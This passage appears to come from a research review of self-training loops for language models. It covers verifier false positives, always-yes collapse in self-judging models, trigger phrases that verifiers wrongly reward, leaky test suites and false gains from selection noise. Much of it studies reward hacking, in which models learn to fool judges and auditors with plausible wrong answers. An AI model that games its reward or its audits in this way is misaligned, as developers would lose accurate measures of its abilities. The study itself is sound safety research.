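Before training, the judge accepted 0.209 × 0.964 + 0.791 × 0.651 = 0.716 of all answers, and most of those it accepted were wrong. Training raised f, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted, from 0.65 to 0.89 on a fixed subset of 128 problems. On the full test set, f reached 0.91 in the run for which Zhou gives details.

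Zhou measured the rise on the subset with the judge frozen in its original state, so it came from changes in the answers rather than the judge. The accepted wrong answers were shorter on average than before and neatly laid out, but they contained arithmetic errors. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead and changed nothing else, accuracy rose by three points and the gap between the pass rate and accuracy barely changed.

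The gap cannot exceed 1 − a, where a is the solver's accuracy, because a judge can wrongly accept only incorrect answers. A solver that is right 20% of the time can therefore have a gap of up to 80 points. When Zhou let the model reason normally, its accuracy was about 84% on a related test and the gap after training was 8.6 points. The extreme result therefore applies to models working on problems they mostly fail, which is also where self-training could improve them most.

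The effect does not appear in every run. Zhou repeated the experiment five times with Google's Gemma-3-12B. The pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three runs, with no significant change in accuracy, and did not rise in the other two.

### Audits by another model

The obvious safeguard is to have a different model check the answers. Zhou gave the Qwen model's answers from before and after training to judges that had not been used in the training. The table covers one run. The overall pass rates are approximate, calculated from Zhou's published error rates and the solver's accuracy, which was about 20% both before and after training.

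| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before | After | Overall pass rate, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the model itself) | 65% | 91% | 72% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% | 65% | 80% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% | 81% | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% | 54% | 58% |
| Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama must all accept | 44% | 55% | 50% | 57% |

A developer who used Gemma as an outside auditor would have seen the success rate rise from 81% to 93% and taken this as confirmation of a gain. Even the panel of three would have shown a gain of about seven points when there was none. Zhou argues that all these judges respond to how plausible an answer looks, so a wrong answer that one accepts is likely to be accepted by the others. Using the panel's verdict as the reward made the problem worse. The share of wrong answers that the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%, and the share accepted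 by Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, rose from 56% to 85%.

The judge accepted far fewer wrong answers when it had to solve the problem before assessing the answer. On the 128-problem subset, a judge told to recompute the solution still accepted 72% of the wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer first, it accepted 1.2%, even though it could see the other answer throughout. A judge that solves the problem independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake. This one solved 93% of the problems, so its false-positive rate could not exceed about 7%.

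That limit depends on the judge being good at the task and making different mistakes from the solver. On programming problems, Zhou had judges choose among 16 candidate programs and compared the chosen programs' pass rates with the results of hidden unit tests. Having the judge commit to its own solution first cut the gap from 38 to 23 points for an 8-billion-parameter judge. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model that had written the programs, the gap grew from 59 to 64 points because most of its own solutions were wrong.

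An audit by another model is therefore good evidence only if the auditor can do the task and works out its answer independently. Its error rate must also be measured on the trained model's answers. Qwen3-14B, for example, accepted 57% of the wrong answers from before training and 77% of those from after.

Zhou also used the independent solution as the training reward. The judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over three runs, but the solver's accuracy stayed about the same, so removing the false reward was not enough to improve it.

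### One set of weights that writes and verifies

In Zhou's frozen-judge test, the solver's answers became more convincing. If the same weights write and judge the answers, training can also make the judge more lenient. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) calls the end point of this leniency *always-yes collapse*, in which the model accepts nearly every response.

The tasks are instructions with several requirements, such as writing exactly three bullet points, mentioning Paris and avoiding the word "travel". A language model turns each instruction into a checklist of yes/no criteria. The model being trained writes a response and judges it against each criterion, and the reward is the fraction of criteria it marks as met. A response that meets two of the three requirements should earn 2/3.

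When the same weights write and judge the responses, an update meant to improve the writing also changes the judging, and the reward rises if the judging becomes more lenient. Once every response gets a yes on every criterion, the model has nothing left to learn from. A separate, fixed judge can't become more lenient during training, so the model can raise its reward only by writing responses that the judge scores higher.

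Dash and colleagues trained Cohere's seven-billion-parameter model, Command R7B, in this way. They tested it on IFEval, a benchmark that uses ordinary code to check whether responses follow instructions. The score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps while the model's own reward improved. In a separate experiment, they kept the judge frozen as the starting model, and the score after 200 steps was almost unchanged at 73.8%.

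Their stabilizer adds two terms to the training objective:

objective = writing reward + λᵥ × judging accuracy − λₚ × yes rate on failed responses.

The judging term trains the model to give the right verdict on examples with known labels and on its own recent responses. To label those responses, the model judges each criterion several times. The loop labels a criterion as met if at least 75% of the verdicts are yes and unmet if at most 37.5% are, and leaves out criteria that fall in between. The last term is a penalty for responses that fail at least one criterion. It makes a yes verdict less likely wherever such a response still received one.

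With the labelled examples, three verdicts per criterion and λₚ = 0.5, the score after 100 steps was 74.8%. Lowering λₚ to 0.1 raised it to 75.6%, and adding the model's own responses raised it to 76.3%. Using eight verdicts instead of three gave 77.0%. These gains are small, since 0.7 points is about four of the benchmark's 541 prompts. With a separate judge, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, the score reached 82.4% after 200 steps.

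The stabilized runs lasted only a quarter as long as the run that collapsed, so they do not show that the method prevents collapse over longer training. The method also needs examples with known verdicts, which means the loop no longer relies on the model's judgement alone.

### When wrong votes do little harm

Vote rewards work surprisingly often despite these failures. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain this by looking at a whole training step instead of a single question. Their runs used 256 questions per step, but even with 64, a question's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. A single wrong label therefore has little effect unless many others push the model in the same direction.

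Suppose each of 100 questions contributes one unit in the right direction, and 25 of them have wrong labels that each add an error of three units. If the errors point in random directions, they mostly cancel, and their sum has a length of about 3 × √25 = 15, or 15% of the useful part. With 10,000 questions and the same share of wrong labels, the error falls to about 150 out of 10,000, or 1.5%. If the errors all point the same way, they add up to 75% of the useful part, however large the batch is.

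The researchers tested this by calculating the updates that different rewards would produce from the same responses. They estimated the cosine between the average update under each reward and the one under correct answers, where 1 means the same direction. The results for Qwen3-1.7B were these:

| Reward | Share of rewards that are wrong | Estimated cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
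| Correct rewards, with some flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| Correct rewards, with some flipped according to length | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| Correct rewards, with more flipped according to length | 31.4% | −0.13 |

The length rule flipped the rewards of the longest correct responses and the shortest wrong ones, so its errors favoured shorter responses on every question. Random flips at the same error rate left the direction unchanged, but the length rule nearly destroyed it. The majority vote's cosine was also 1, within the margin of error, on all five models tested. Estimates can slightly exceed 1 because of sampling noise.

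The main difference between the cases is whether the errors share a direction across questions. The number of wrong labels matters much less. Before a model collapses, its wrong majority answers are mostly specific to each question, such as 17 on one and 250 on another, so their effects cancel. If 0 becomes the majority answer to many questions, those wrong labels all reward the same behaviour and reinforce each other. A judge that prefers plausible-looking answers makes a shared error from the beginning, though that error can be small at first. For one widely available reward model (a model trained to score responses), Wilson and colleagues measured a cosine of 0.98.

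Their training runs were too short to show a collapse. They report results up to step 20, when the model had seen about 5,100 questions. Shafayat and colleagues' model peaked on DAPO after 6,400 to 9,600 questions, though they used a different model and much smaller batches. There were also early signs of trouble, as the vote's errors at different steps were slightly aligned and added up somewhat faster than random errors would, and the model's outputs became sharply more random after step 15. Large batches don't guarantee that training will avoid collapse, since plain voting collapsed in Zhang and colleagues' experiments with 128 questions per step.

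Even in the short runs, rewarding majority answers improved the model less than rewarding correct answers. On MATH-500, it raised the accuracy of a single answer by 23.7 percentage points, compared with 26.2 when correct answers were rewarded. The accuracy of the majority among 64 answers rose by only 2.6 points, compared with 9.9. The model mostly learned to give its existing majority answer more reliably. However, of the 66 hardest-level problems on which the starting model's majority was wrong, 13 had a correct majority after training, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce. None of these problems was in the training run, so the improvement must have come from training on other questions.

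The same reasoning suggests drawing fresh and varied questions, because a model that returns to the same ones can accumulate the same errors. This fits R-Zero's decline, in which repeated questions seemed to do more harm than wrong labels. The reasoning also favours labels from the current model over labels from the frozen starting model. Wilson and colleagues found that the frozen model's votes were nearly as accurate but delivered far less of the useful update. Shafayat and colleagues, however, had found fixed labels about as effective as fresh ones, and more stable over a longer run. The slow teacher is a compromise between the current and frozen models, and in Zhang and colleagues' experiments it generally produced better models than a frozen teacher.

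## How verifier errors and data filters decide the outcome

When a loop picks answers by vote, wrong votes do little harm if they are spread across different answers. Test suites, proof checkers and judges also accept wrong work, and their error rates alone are also a poor guide to the damage. With the same verifier, a loop can collect mostly correct training data on one set of tasks and mostly wrong data on another.

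### The precision of the accepted data

Let p be the solver's true success on a task. As in the formula for a judge's pass rate, t is the share of correct solutions that the verifier accepts (its *true-positive rate*), and f is its false-positive rate. Of all attempts, a share pt is correct and accepted, and a share (1 − p)f is wrong but accepted, so

precision = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

For a verifier with t = 0.95 and f = 0.10, this gives:

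| True success p | Correct and accepted | Wrong and accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 57.0% | 4.0% | 0.93 |
| 0.30 | 28.5% | 7.0% | 0.80 |
| 0.05 | 4.75% | 9.5% | 0.33 |
| 0.01 | 0.95% | 9.9% | 0.09 |

Hard tasks add many false positives to the pool because most of the solutions the verifier checks are wrong. At p = 0.05, accepting every correct solution would raise precision only to 0.34, while halving the false-positive rate would raise it to 0.50.

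Loops often make this worse by keeping a fixed number of solutions per task. Suppose half the tasks have p = 0.30 and the other half have p = 0.05. If the loop keeps everything the verifier accepts, 67% of the pool is correct. If it keeps one accepted solution per task, the hard tasks contribute as many solutions as the easy ones, and the correct share drops to 57%.

A proposer rewarded for difficulty shifts the loop towards the lower rows of the table. It can even earn a reward for impossible tasks, which add only wrong solutions to the pool. The verifier accepts each wrong attempt with probability 0.10, so at least one of eight attempts passes more often than not. The usual reward, 1 − s, averages 0.47 on these tasks, compared with a maximum of 0.65 for any task.

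### What wrong solutions cost

*The Verifier is the Curriculum* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured the value of filter precision by changing only the filter in a self-training loop. The model, Qwen3-14B, had to write a complete project for the Godot game engine from a one-paragraph brief. It first trained on 111 reference projects, then wrote more projects and also trained on 67 that passed a filter.

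The strict filter required a game to launch without errors. The lenient filter only checked that the project opened, and ignored errors in the code. It accepted 887 of 888 projects, of which 73 launched without errors. On kinds of game that the model had not trained on, one round of training with the strict filter raised the share that launched without errors from 8.8% to 13.6%. After one round with the lenient filter, the share was 8.6%.

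Two more rounds with the strict filter brought clean launches to 42.2%. The filter selects for clean launches, so this figure could overstate the improvement. According to a judge that was not used in training, projects that both launched and followed the brief rose from 5.0 to 14.4 per 100. That is roughly a threefold gain, compared with an almost fivefold gain in clean launches.

In a second experiment, the researchers controlled precision directly. They trained Qwen3-4B on 1,300 solutions to APPS programming problems and varied the share that passed all the tests, keeping the problems and the number of solutions fixed. The table shows the gain on 470 held-out problems, averaged over 23 training runs, from a starting accuracy of about 20%:

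| Share of correct solutions | Gain in accuracy (points) | Share × gain from all-correct data |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7.39 | 7.39 |
| 87.5% | 6.32 | 6.47 |
| 75% | 5.37 | 5.54 |
| 50% | 3.59 | 3.69 |
| 25% | 1.89 | 1.85 |

The gain is almost exactly proportional to precision. A wrong solution takes the place of a correct one and adds almost nothing, but it does not undo what the model learns from the correct ones. If this pattern holds, training on the pool with a precision of 0.33 would produce about a third of the possible gain.

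"Correct" here means that a program passed the APPS tests, which mostly let wrong programs through, according to He and colleagues. The evaluation used the same kind of tests, so the straight line describes precision as those tests measure it.

False negatives barely affect accuracy in this setting. When Zhou and colleagues hid three quarters of each problem's correct solutions from the filter but still selected the same number of solutions, accuracy fell by 0.03 points. Replacing a quarter of the solutions with wrong ones lowered it by 1.58 points. Correct solutions are much alike, so the loop can lose some without much harm if it samples enough.

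Reinforcement learning changes this, because a wrongly rejected solution counts against the model. When the verifier wrongly rejected a quarter of the correct solutions, 60.8% of training attempts were truly correct, compared with 69.6% under an accurate verifier. The results on held-out problems were too uncertain to show which kind of error did more damage. Still, the experiment supports Wilf and colleagues' choice of fine-tuning for their Verus loop.

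### Youden's index

A reinforcement-learning update compares attempts at the same task, so its direction depends on whether correct attempts earn more than wrong ones. On average a correct attempt earns t and a wrong one earns f. The difference is called *Youden's index*:

J = t − f.

Let J be the rate at which a verifier accepts correct answers minus f, the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. A perfect verifier has J = 1, and one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often has J = 0. If a fraction p of the solver's attempts are correct and each accepted attempt earns a reward of 1, the average reward is f + pJ. Correct attempts earn (1 − p)J more than this on average, and wrong ones earn pJ less. The update therefore makes correct answers more likely if J is positive and less likely if J is negative. Likewise, filtered data is more accurate than the solver's raw output exactly when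 J > 0.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, extended this argument to a whole training run on fixed tasks. In their mathematical model, wrong answers die out if J > 0 and take over if J < 0, while at J = 0 the model drifts without improving. Verifier noise that leaves J above 0 only slows learning. The result assumes that the model already solves the task sometimes and that no penalty keeps it close to its starting point. With such a penalty, the final accuracy also depends on the size of J.

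To test the prediction, they trained Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems and flipped the verifier's verdicts at random. The starting model solved 12.8% of the validation problems. These are the averages over five runs per setting:

| J | Wrong solutions accepted | Correct solutions rejected | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
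| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The sign of J predicted the direction of change every time. The claim that noisy runs eventually catch up remains untested, because training stopped after 1,410 steps with those runs still behind. The two rows with J = 0.3 have different results, so J does not determine the outcome by itself. In this experiment, false positives did more harm than false negatives.

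### Random errors mostly slow learning

Random verifier noise of up to about 15% seems to do little harm. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems. They reversed every test result for all attempts at a problem together, with a set probability. Near the end of training, the average score was within one point of the noise-free result at each rate tested from 5% to 20%, about two points lower at 30%, and substantially lower at 40%. The uncertainty is larger than the smaller differences. At 20% noise, the 95% interval runs from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better.

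Reversing all the results for a problem reverses the update from that problem. At 15% noise, 85% of the updates point the right way and 15% the opposite way, so on average 70% of the useful signal remains. Flipping individual test results did more damage, because it scrambles the ranking of attempts within a group. At a rate of 10%, runs with individual flips ended at 0.852, compared with 0.883 for whole-group flips and 0.884 without noise, though only two runs used individual flips.

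Tolerance of verifier errors also varies between models. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, October 2026), a synthesis of 58 studies of verifier errors, describes an experiment that flipped the rewards on a fixed share of mathematics questions. Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with rewards flipped on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% with none flipped. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, even though J is 0.4 at that level and the theory predicts only slower learning.

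Plesner and colleagues also redrew the noise each time the model was given a problem, whereas a real test suite with a missing case accepts the same wrong program every time. When they used a language model as the verifier instead, the result depended heavily on which model they chose. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 0.871, close to the 0.900 reached with real tests. With a four-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 0.704 and then fell, while the reward it gave kept rising. They did only one run with each judge.

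### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Two verifiers can start with the same error rates and lead to opposite results. Suppose a solver is right 5% of the time, and both verifiers again have t = 0.95 and f = 0.10. For simplicity, suppose also that each round of training makes the model reproduce the accepted data exactly. One verifier accepts a random tenth of the wrong solutions. The other accepts any wrong solution that contains a certain phrase, which a tenth of them contain at first.

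| Rounds of training | Random errors: true success | Measured success | Phrase errors: true success | Measured success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 14% | 5% | 14% |
| 1 | 33% | 38% | 33% | 98% |
| 2 | 83% | 80% | 32% | 98% |

After one round, every wrong solution from the model trained with the phrase-sensitive verifier contains the phrase. The verifier's false-positive rate has risen from 0.10 to 1, so J (the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate) has fallen from 0.85 to −0.05. The model has stopped improving, even though its measured success rate is excellent.

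Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) produced this effect in real training in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. Their models added and subtracted decimal numbers, so the researchers always knew the right answer and could insert errors into an otherwise perfect verifier. When the verifier accepted every response containing the word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off below the normal result. When it accepted every response containing "python", accuracy collapsed. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% and 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for accurate checking.

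The words had such different effects because the models learned a style of response along with each word. A model could open with "Certainly" and then do the arithmetic as before, but with "python" it wrote code it could not run and made up the output.

A verifier with lopsided errors led to a collapse, while one that accepted near misses evenly on both sides of the right answer led to a plateau, even though it accepted more wrong answers. The overall error rate therefore did not predict the outcome. A likely reason is that aiming for the true value remains a good strategy only when the errors are centred on it.

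Systematic false negatives were less harmful. When the verifier rejected correct answers in one common mathematical format, the model stopped using that format and eventually did about as well as with accurate checking.

In their synthesis, Gupta and Joshi find the same pattern with ordinary verifiers. In one study, a language-model judge tended to accept responses that began like reasoning, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became only the phrase "Thought Process:". With another judge, five of ten runs collapsed, mostly to empty answers. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm depends mainly on whether the model can find a verifier error and reproduce it.

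This explanation can become circular if researchers call an error exploitable only after a model has exploited it. Egashira's experiments partly avoid this problem, because the damage tracked how often the trigger appeared at the start and how much advantage it gave, both of which can be measured early. A trigger that worked only half the time, for example, was not worth learning. The evidence is also narrow. Of the 46 studies in the synthesis that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model.

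### Leaky tests that did not spread

Persistent false positives do not necessarily increase during training. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested this on ordinary coding tasks, with predictions and an analysis plan fixed in advance. Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B was trained on 250 short Python problems for 400 steps. One version of the training rewarded programs that passed the roughly three tests that come with each problem, and the other rewarded programs that passed a separate set of about 105. Zhang ran each version five times and scored all the trained models on 292 other problems using the larger test sets.

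The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points. On the other problems, the models trained with strong tests scored only 0.20 points higher than those trained with weak tests, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to 0.74. The whole interval is below 1.5 points, the smallest loss that would count as harm under the plan. The share of false positives among rewarded programs did not detectably grow during training.

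Some programs that failed the larger test sets were acceptable, because those sets also contain mistakes. Zhang examined all 2,821 apparent false positives and classed 47.6% as truly wrong, with an interval from 36% to 61%, so the weak tests did reward programs with real bugs.

The bugs had little in common, which probably explains why they did not spread. On one task whose tests repeatedly accepted wrong programs, all 55 of those programs were different. Untrained models already made the same kinds of mistake, so training seems to have preserved old errors without teaching new ones. The updates also seldom favoured wrong code over right code, since both get the same reward when both pass. But in about 12% of the groups with a passing program, every passing program was wrong.

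Before training, Zhang sampled 16 solutions per task from the untrained model and counted how many passed the weak tests but failed the strong ones. This count predicted which tasks would produce false positives during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80, and of 0.81 and 0.70 in two other model families. None of these models had more than 1.5 billion parameters, and a more capable model trained for longer might find a trick that works on many tasks. Training with weak tests may also have hurt performance on held-out problems with leaky tests. Models trained this way did 1.6 points worse on those problems, but this result came from an unplanned analysis and did not clearly recur in the other families.

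### Seven ways to degrade a verifier

A test suite only approximately measures correctness. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a task in which a program can calculate the true score of every response. The model has to explain why an access policy allowed or blocked an action. Each case has ten features, such as the user's role or the type of data, but only some of them affect the decision. A good explanation cites those and leaves out the rest.

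The researchers trained a four-billion-parameter model for 150 steps with the exact score as its reward, then with seven kinds of degraded verifier. The starting model scored 0.731 on policies that played no part in training. The table shows the true scores after training for six of the rewards, with two numbers where there were two runs:

| What the verifier rewarded | True score |
|---|---|
| The exact score | 0.838, 0.905 |
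| Citing features that are enough to fix the decision | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Stating the right decision, whatever the explanation | 0.714 |
| The exact score, with each feature misread 15% of the time | 0.678, 0.648 |
| The exact score under an outdated policy with one rule missing | 0.875, 0.840 |
| A score based on a language model's reading of the citations | 0.865 |

Citing every feature is always enough to determine the decision, so the second verifier could not detect when the model cited unnecessary features. In one late example, the model cited eight features when three would have been enough. In the run that ended with a true score of 0.667, the verifier's score was 0.940.

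The verifier that checked only the decision failed for a different reason. Nearly every response stated the right decision, so all the attempts in a group received the same reward, and the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps. The outdated policy did no harm because it still ranked most explanations in the right order. The poor result with 15% noise does not contradict Plesner and colleagues' findings, because a 15% chance of misreading each of ten features corrupts about 80% of the explanations.

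Arunkumar and colleagues could largely anticipate these outcomes by checking each verifier before training. They gave it pairs of explanations with known true scores and counted how often it preferred the worse one. The rate was 50% for the decision-only verifier, 21% for the one that missed padding, and 4% or less for two outdated policies. For a given rate of wrong preferences, verifiers that scored too high did about twice as much damage as those that scored too low.

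The researchers fitted that relationship after the first set of runs, so its success there is weak evidence. They then repeated the padding experiment in ten more settings with different software and models. The degraded verifier lowered the true score in all ten, and by more than two standard errors in seven. But the loss ranged from 0.02 to 0.10, compared with about 0.22 originally, and they could not explain the difference. The check seems to predict the kind of failure better than its severity.

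### Survive or Collapse

In a full loop, errors can also enter through the tasks. *Survive or Collapse* (May 2026) compares mistakes in the reward with mistakes in the data filter. Qwen3-4B-Base wrote Python programs as the proposer and predicted their printed output as the solver. The filter admitted a program to the pool only if it ran and gave the same output twice. With the filter off, any proposal in a readable format entered the pool, even if the program crashed.

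The solver earned its reward either for matching the real output or for agreeing with its other attempts. The proposer earned more when the solver did badly, judged against either the real output or the output that the proposer had claimed. The researchers ran seven of the eight combinations, and repeated them in a toy language whose programs always return a single whole number:

| Filter | Proposer's answer key | Solver's reward | Accuracy, Python | Accuracy, toy language |
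|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Real output | Real output | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Real output | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Own claim | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | Real output | Real output | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Own claim | Real output | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | Real output | Agreement | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | Own claim | Agreement | 0.007 | 0.18 |

The starting model scored about 0.14 in Python and 0.53 in the toy language. In Python, every filtered run improved greatly and every unfiltered run collapsed.

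Without the filter, a solver rewarded for agreement settled on shared answers unrelated to the programs. A solver rewarded for the real output failed because the pool filled with programs whose output changes between runs, such as those that print a set in varying order. The solver rewarded for agreement collapsed sooner when its proposer was judged against real outputs. The researchers suggest that clean, well-formed programs make it easier to settle on a shared answer, but they did not test this separately.

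### The gap between reward and correctness

The researchers followed the collapse by subtracting the solver's true accuracy on its training tasks from its average reward. For a verifier that accepts or rejects, this gap is

measured success − true success = (1 − p)f − p(1 − t),

the wrong solutions it accepts minus the correct ones it rejects. In the earlier example with the phrase, the gap grows from 9 to 65 points in one round, while with random errors it shrinks to 5. A large gap can be harmless if it is stable, as with Zhang's leaky tests. Growth is the warning sign, because it suggests that the model is learning the verifier's errors. Calculating the gap requires correct answers for at least a sample of the training tasks, which here came from running the programs.

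In the unfiltered Python runs with an agreement reward, the gap reached almost 1, its maximum, within about 200 steps. The researchers then let a fixed share of invalid programs through the filter, using the version in which neither role saw the real outputs. When the filter let none through, the gap late in training was 0.16. Letting 5% through raised the gap to 0.44, but accuracy at predicting outputs only fell from 0.674 to 0.668. Accuracy was still 0.651 at 20% but fell to 0.004 at 40%.

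An average over several kinds of validation task hid that collapse. At a 40% leak the average was 0.329, slightly above its starting value of 0.313, so comparing the model only with its earlier version would have shown no problem. The failure would have been clear from a comparison with the run without a leak, which had reached 0.619. The average fell below its starting value only at a 70% leak.

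This experiment shows that bad tasks can ruin a self-training loop, but it does not establish a new threshold for Youden's index (J). *Survive or Collapse* presents it as evidence that such loops need a much higher J than training on fixed tasks does. The filter accepts every valid program and a share ε of the invalid ones, so its J is 1 − ε, which is still 0.6 at the 40% leak. That value measures how well the filter separates valid tasks from invalid ones, whereas J in Rad and colleagues' theory measures how well a verifier separates correct answers from incorrect ones. The solver was rewarded for agreement, and the filter's error rate does not measure how often that reward was wrong.

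### How far the filter's protection extends

The paper concludes that a strict filter is enough for stability, whatever the reward. It doesn't report error bars or the number of training runs per setting. The only random seed it lists controls which invalid programs leak through, so each result is best treated as a single run. Chance is unlikely to explain why all three filtered Python runs ended near 0.7 and all four unfiltered ones near zero. Smaller differences, such as the speed of collapse and the gap between 0.67 and 0.71, are much less certain.

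One comparison suggests that results vary from run to run. A 5% leak from the start left accuracy at 0.668. When the researchers introduced the same leak after 150 steps without one, accuracy at step 500 was only 0.481, compared with 0.686 with no leak at all. They take this as proof that a late leak is also harmful. But it is odd that a leak would do more damage when it starts later, and repeated runs would show whether the difference is real.

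The toy language also limits the conclusion. In it, the unfiltered solvers rewarded for real outputs stayed near their starting accuracy. The researchers reasonably point out that every valid program in this language has one definite output, so the language already prevents some of the problems the filter is meant to remove. The difference between 0.58 without the filter and 0.60 to 0.63 with it could also be chance, because the test used 150 programs and each score has a standard error of about four points.

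The loop still uses outside information, so the result doesn't show that a loop can work without it. The filter runs every program, so execution decides what the model trains on even when both rewards ignore the real output. The filter guarantees that each question has an answer, though the solver never receives it.

It is doubtful that a validity filter is enough over a longer run. The runs lasted at most 700 steps with eight solver questions each, or about 5,600 questions. Shafayat and colleagues' vote-trained model was still improving at that point and collapsed later, even though its problems were written by humans, had definite answers, and would have passed any reasonable validity filter. Gupta and Joshi also cite a study in which every reward based on the model's own outputs eventually led to collapse, by roughly 1,000 steps in even the most stable settings. A validity filter can prevent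 the rapid collapse caused by meaningless tasks, but a model can still agree on wrong answers to valid questions.

A valid task can also be useless, like the theorems padded with "or" that a sound proof checker accepted. Even the fully grounded, filtered Python run stopped improving after about 440 steps. It learned quickly for the first 160 steps, while the proposer was still adding new problems, and more slowly as it went back over old ones. In the leak experiment, the run with the strictest filter eventually accepted fewer than 1% of new proposals, mostly because the rest were no longer the right difficulty for the solver.

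## Gains produced by selection and measurement noise

A self-training loop that keeps whatever scores best on a noisy measure can show apparent progress even when its verifier makes no mistakes, its tasks are sound and its model has learned nothing.

### A loop in which every proposal is useless

Many loops select among whole versions of a system. The loop tries a change, such as a new prompt or another round of training, scores the changed version on a fixed set of development problems, and keeps it if it beats the current best. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analyzes the case where all the versions are equally good and their scores differ only by chance.

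Suppose the loop scores the initial version and then N proposals, with independent errors. Proposal number i replaces the current best only if its score is the highest of the i + 1 scores so far. Each of those scores is equally likely to be the highest, so the chance is 1/(i + 1). The expected number of accepted changes is therefore

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(N + 1).

If the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the expected gain in the score is σ times the expected maximum of N + 1 draws from a standard normal distribution.

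Take 99 proposals and 200 development problems, each of which every version solves half the time. The standard deviation of a score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200), or 3.54 percentage points, and the expected maximum of 100 draws is 2.51. The loop accepts about 4.2 useless changes and reports a gain of 2.51 × 3.54 = 8.9 points. Its log would show accuracy climbing from 50% to about 59% in four steps. The same calculation for other numbers of proposals gives:

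| Useless proposals | Expected accepted changes | Expected false gain |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.9 | 7.0 points |
| 99 | 4.2 | 8.9 points |
| 1,000 | 6.5 | 11.5 points |

The formula for the number of accepted changes assumes that scores never tie. With 200 problems they sometimes do, and a loop that rejects ties would accept somewhat fewer changes but end with about the same false gain.

The false gain depends on the total number of versions the loop scores, regardless of how it divides them into rounds. Picking the best of many training checkpoints or random seeds on a benchmark inflates the reported result in the same way. The expected gain is zero on new problems with an unbiased grader.

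Errors in a real loop are correlated because every version is scored on the same development problems. Suppose every version solves 80 of the 200 problems, no version solves another 80, and the remaining 40 are coin flips. Average accuracy is still 50%, but the standard deviation of the scores falls to 1.58 points and the expected false gain to 4.0 points. In general, if every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the false gain is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). Apart from ties, the number of accepted changes stays the same, since each version is still equally likely to have the highest score. If the errors are perfectly correlated, all the versions score the same and the loop accepts nothing. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the null loop as a reference point, not as a bound on what real loops do.

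Real loops show this effect. Chen and colleagues cite Athanor, a system that searches for better ways to train models. When its developers re-evaluated 23 of their best candidates, 19 had a first score higher than the average of their later scores. A coding agent called the Mendel Gödel Machine improved from 50.8% to 93.2% on the 60 tasks that guided its changes, but by only 10.0 and 13.3 points on two benchmarks that did not guide them. That gap may also reflect changes that helped only with those 60 tasks.

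A *null control* measures the false gain directly. Developers run the same loop with feedback that cannot help, such as shuffled scores, or run the same evaluation on a model that the loop did not train. They can also require more evidence before the loop accepts a change. Chen and colleagues report that one such rule, which accounts for repeated use of the same problems, cut false acceptances from as much as 20.7% to zero in live experiments.

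### Audits that share the judge's bias

New problems remove the effect of selection only if the grader is also independent. Chen and colleagues split the error in a version's development score into random noise and a systematic bias b, such as a judge's preference for long or plausible answers. The auditing grader shares a fraction λ of that bias. Then

expected audited gain = expected true gain + λ × expected rise in b.

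If training raises b by 20 points and λ is 0.5, the audit overstates the improvement by 10 points. Adding test problems makes the audit more precise but does not reduce this error.

Using a grader from another company does not make λ zero. In Zhou's experiment with a model that judged its own answers, the judge's pass rate rose by about 20 points and Gemma's by about 12, while accuracy stayed flat. This puts λ for Gemma at roughly 0.6. Estimating λ requires comparing the grader with a reference whose errors are unrelated to b, such as answers with known labels or a program that tests the property directly.

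### How often researchers check

Chen and colleagues also counted how many studies take these precautions. They found 90 papers that tested a loop of their own and described it as "recursive self-improvement", meaning that the system gets better at improving itself. Of these, 60% evaluated the result on tasks not used for selection. Only 22% ran the whole loop at least twice and audited the outcomes, and 19% reported a null control. Eleven reported the checkpoint that scored best on the evaluation benchmark itself.

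The first two figures are probably too high. A language model did most of the coding. A person independently coded a random sample, and where the two disagreed, a third reader agreed with the person in 174 of 177 cases. Among the 22 sampled studies that described their loops as recursive self-improvement, 45% used tasks that played no part in selection, and 14% audited two or more reruns. Null controls may be more common than the census suggests, because their share was higher in the corrected sample.

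Without a control, readers cannot tell how much of a gain came from selection, although the result may still be correct. They also cannot tell from a single run whether the loop would work again.

### An untrained model that appears to learn

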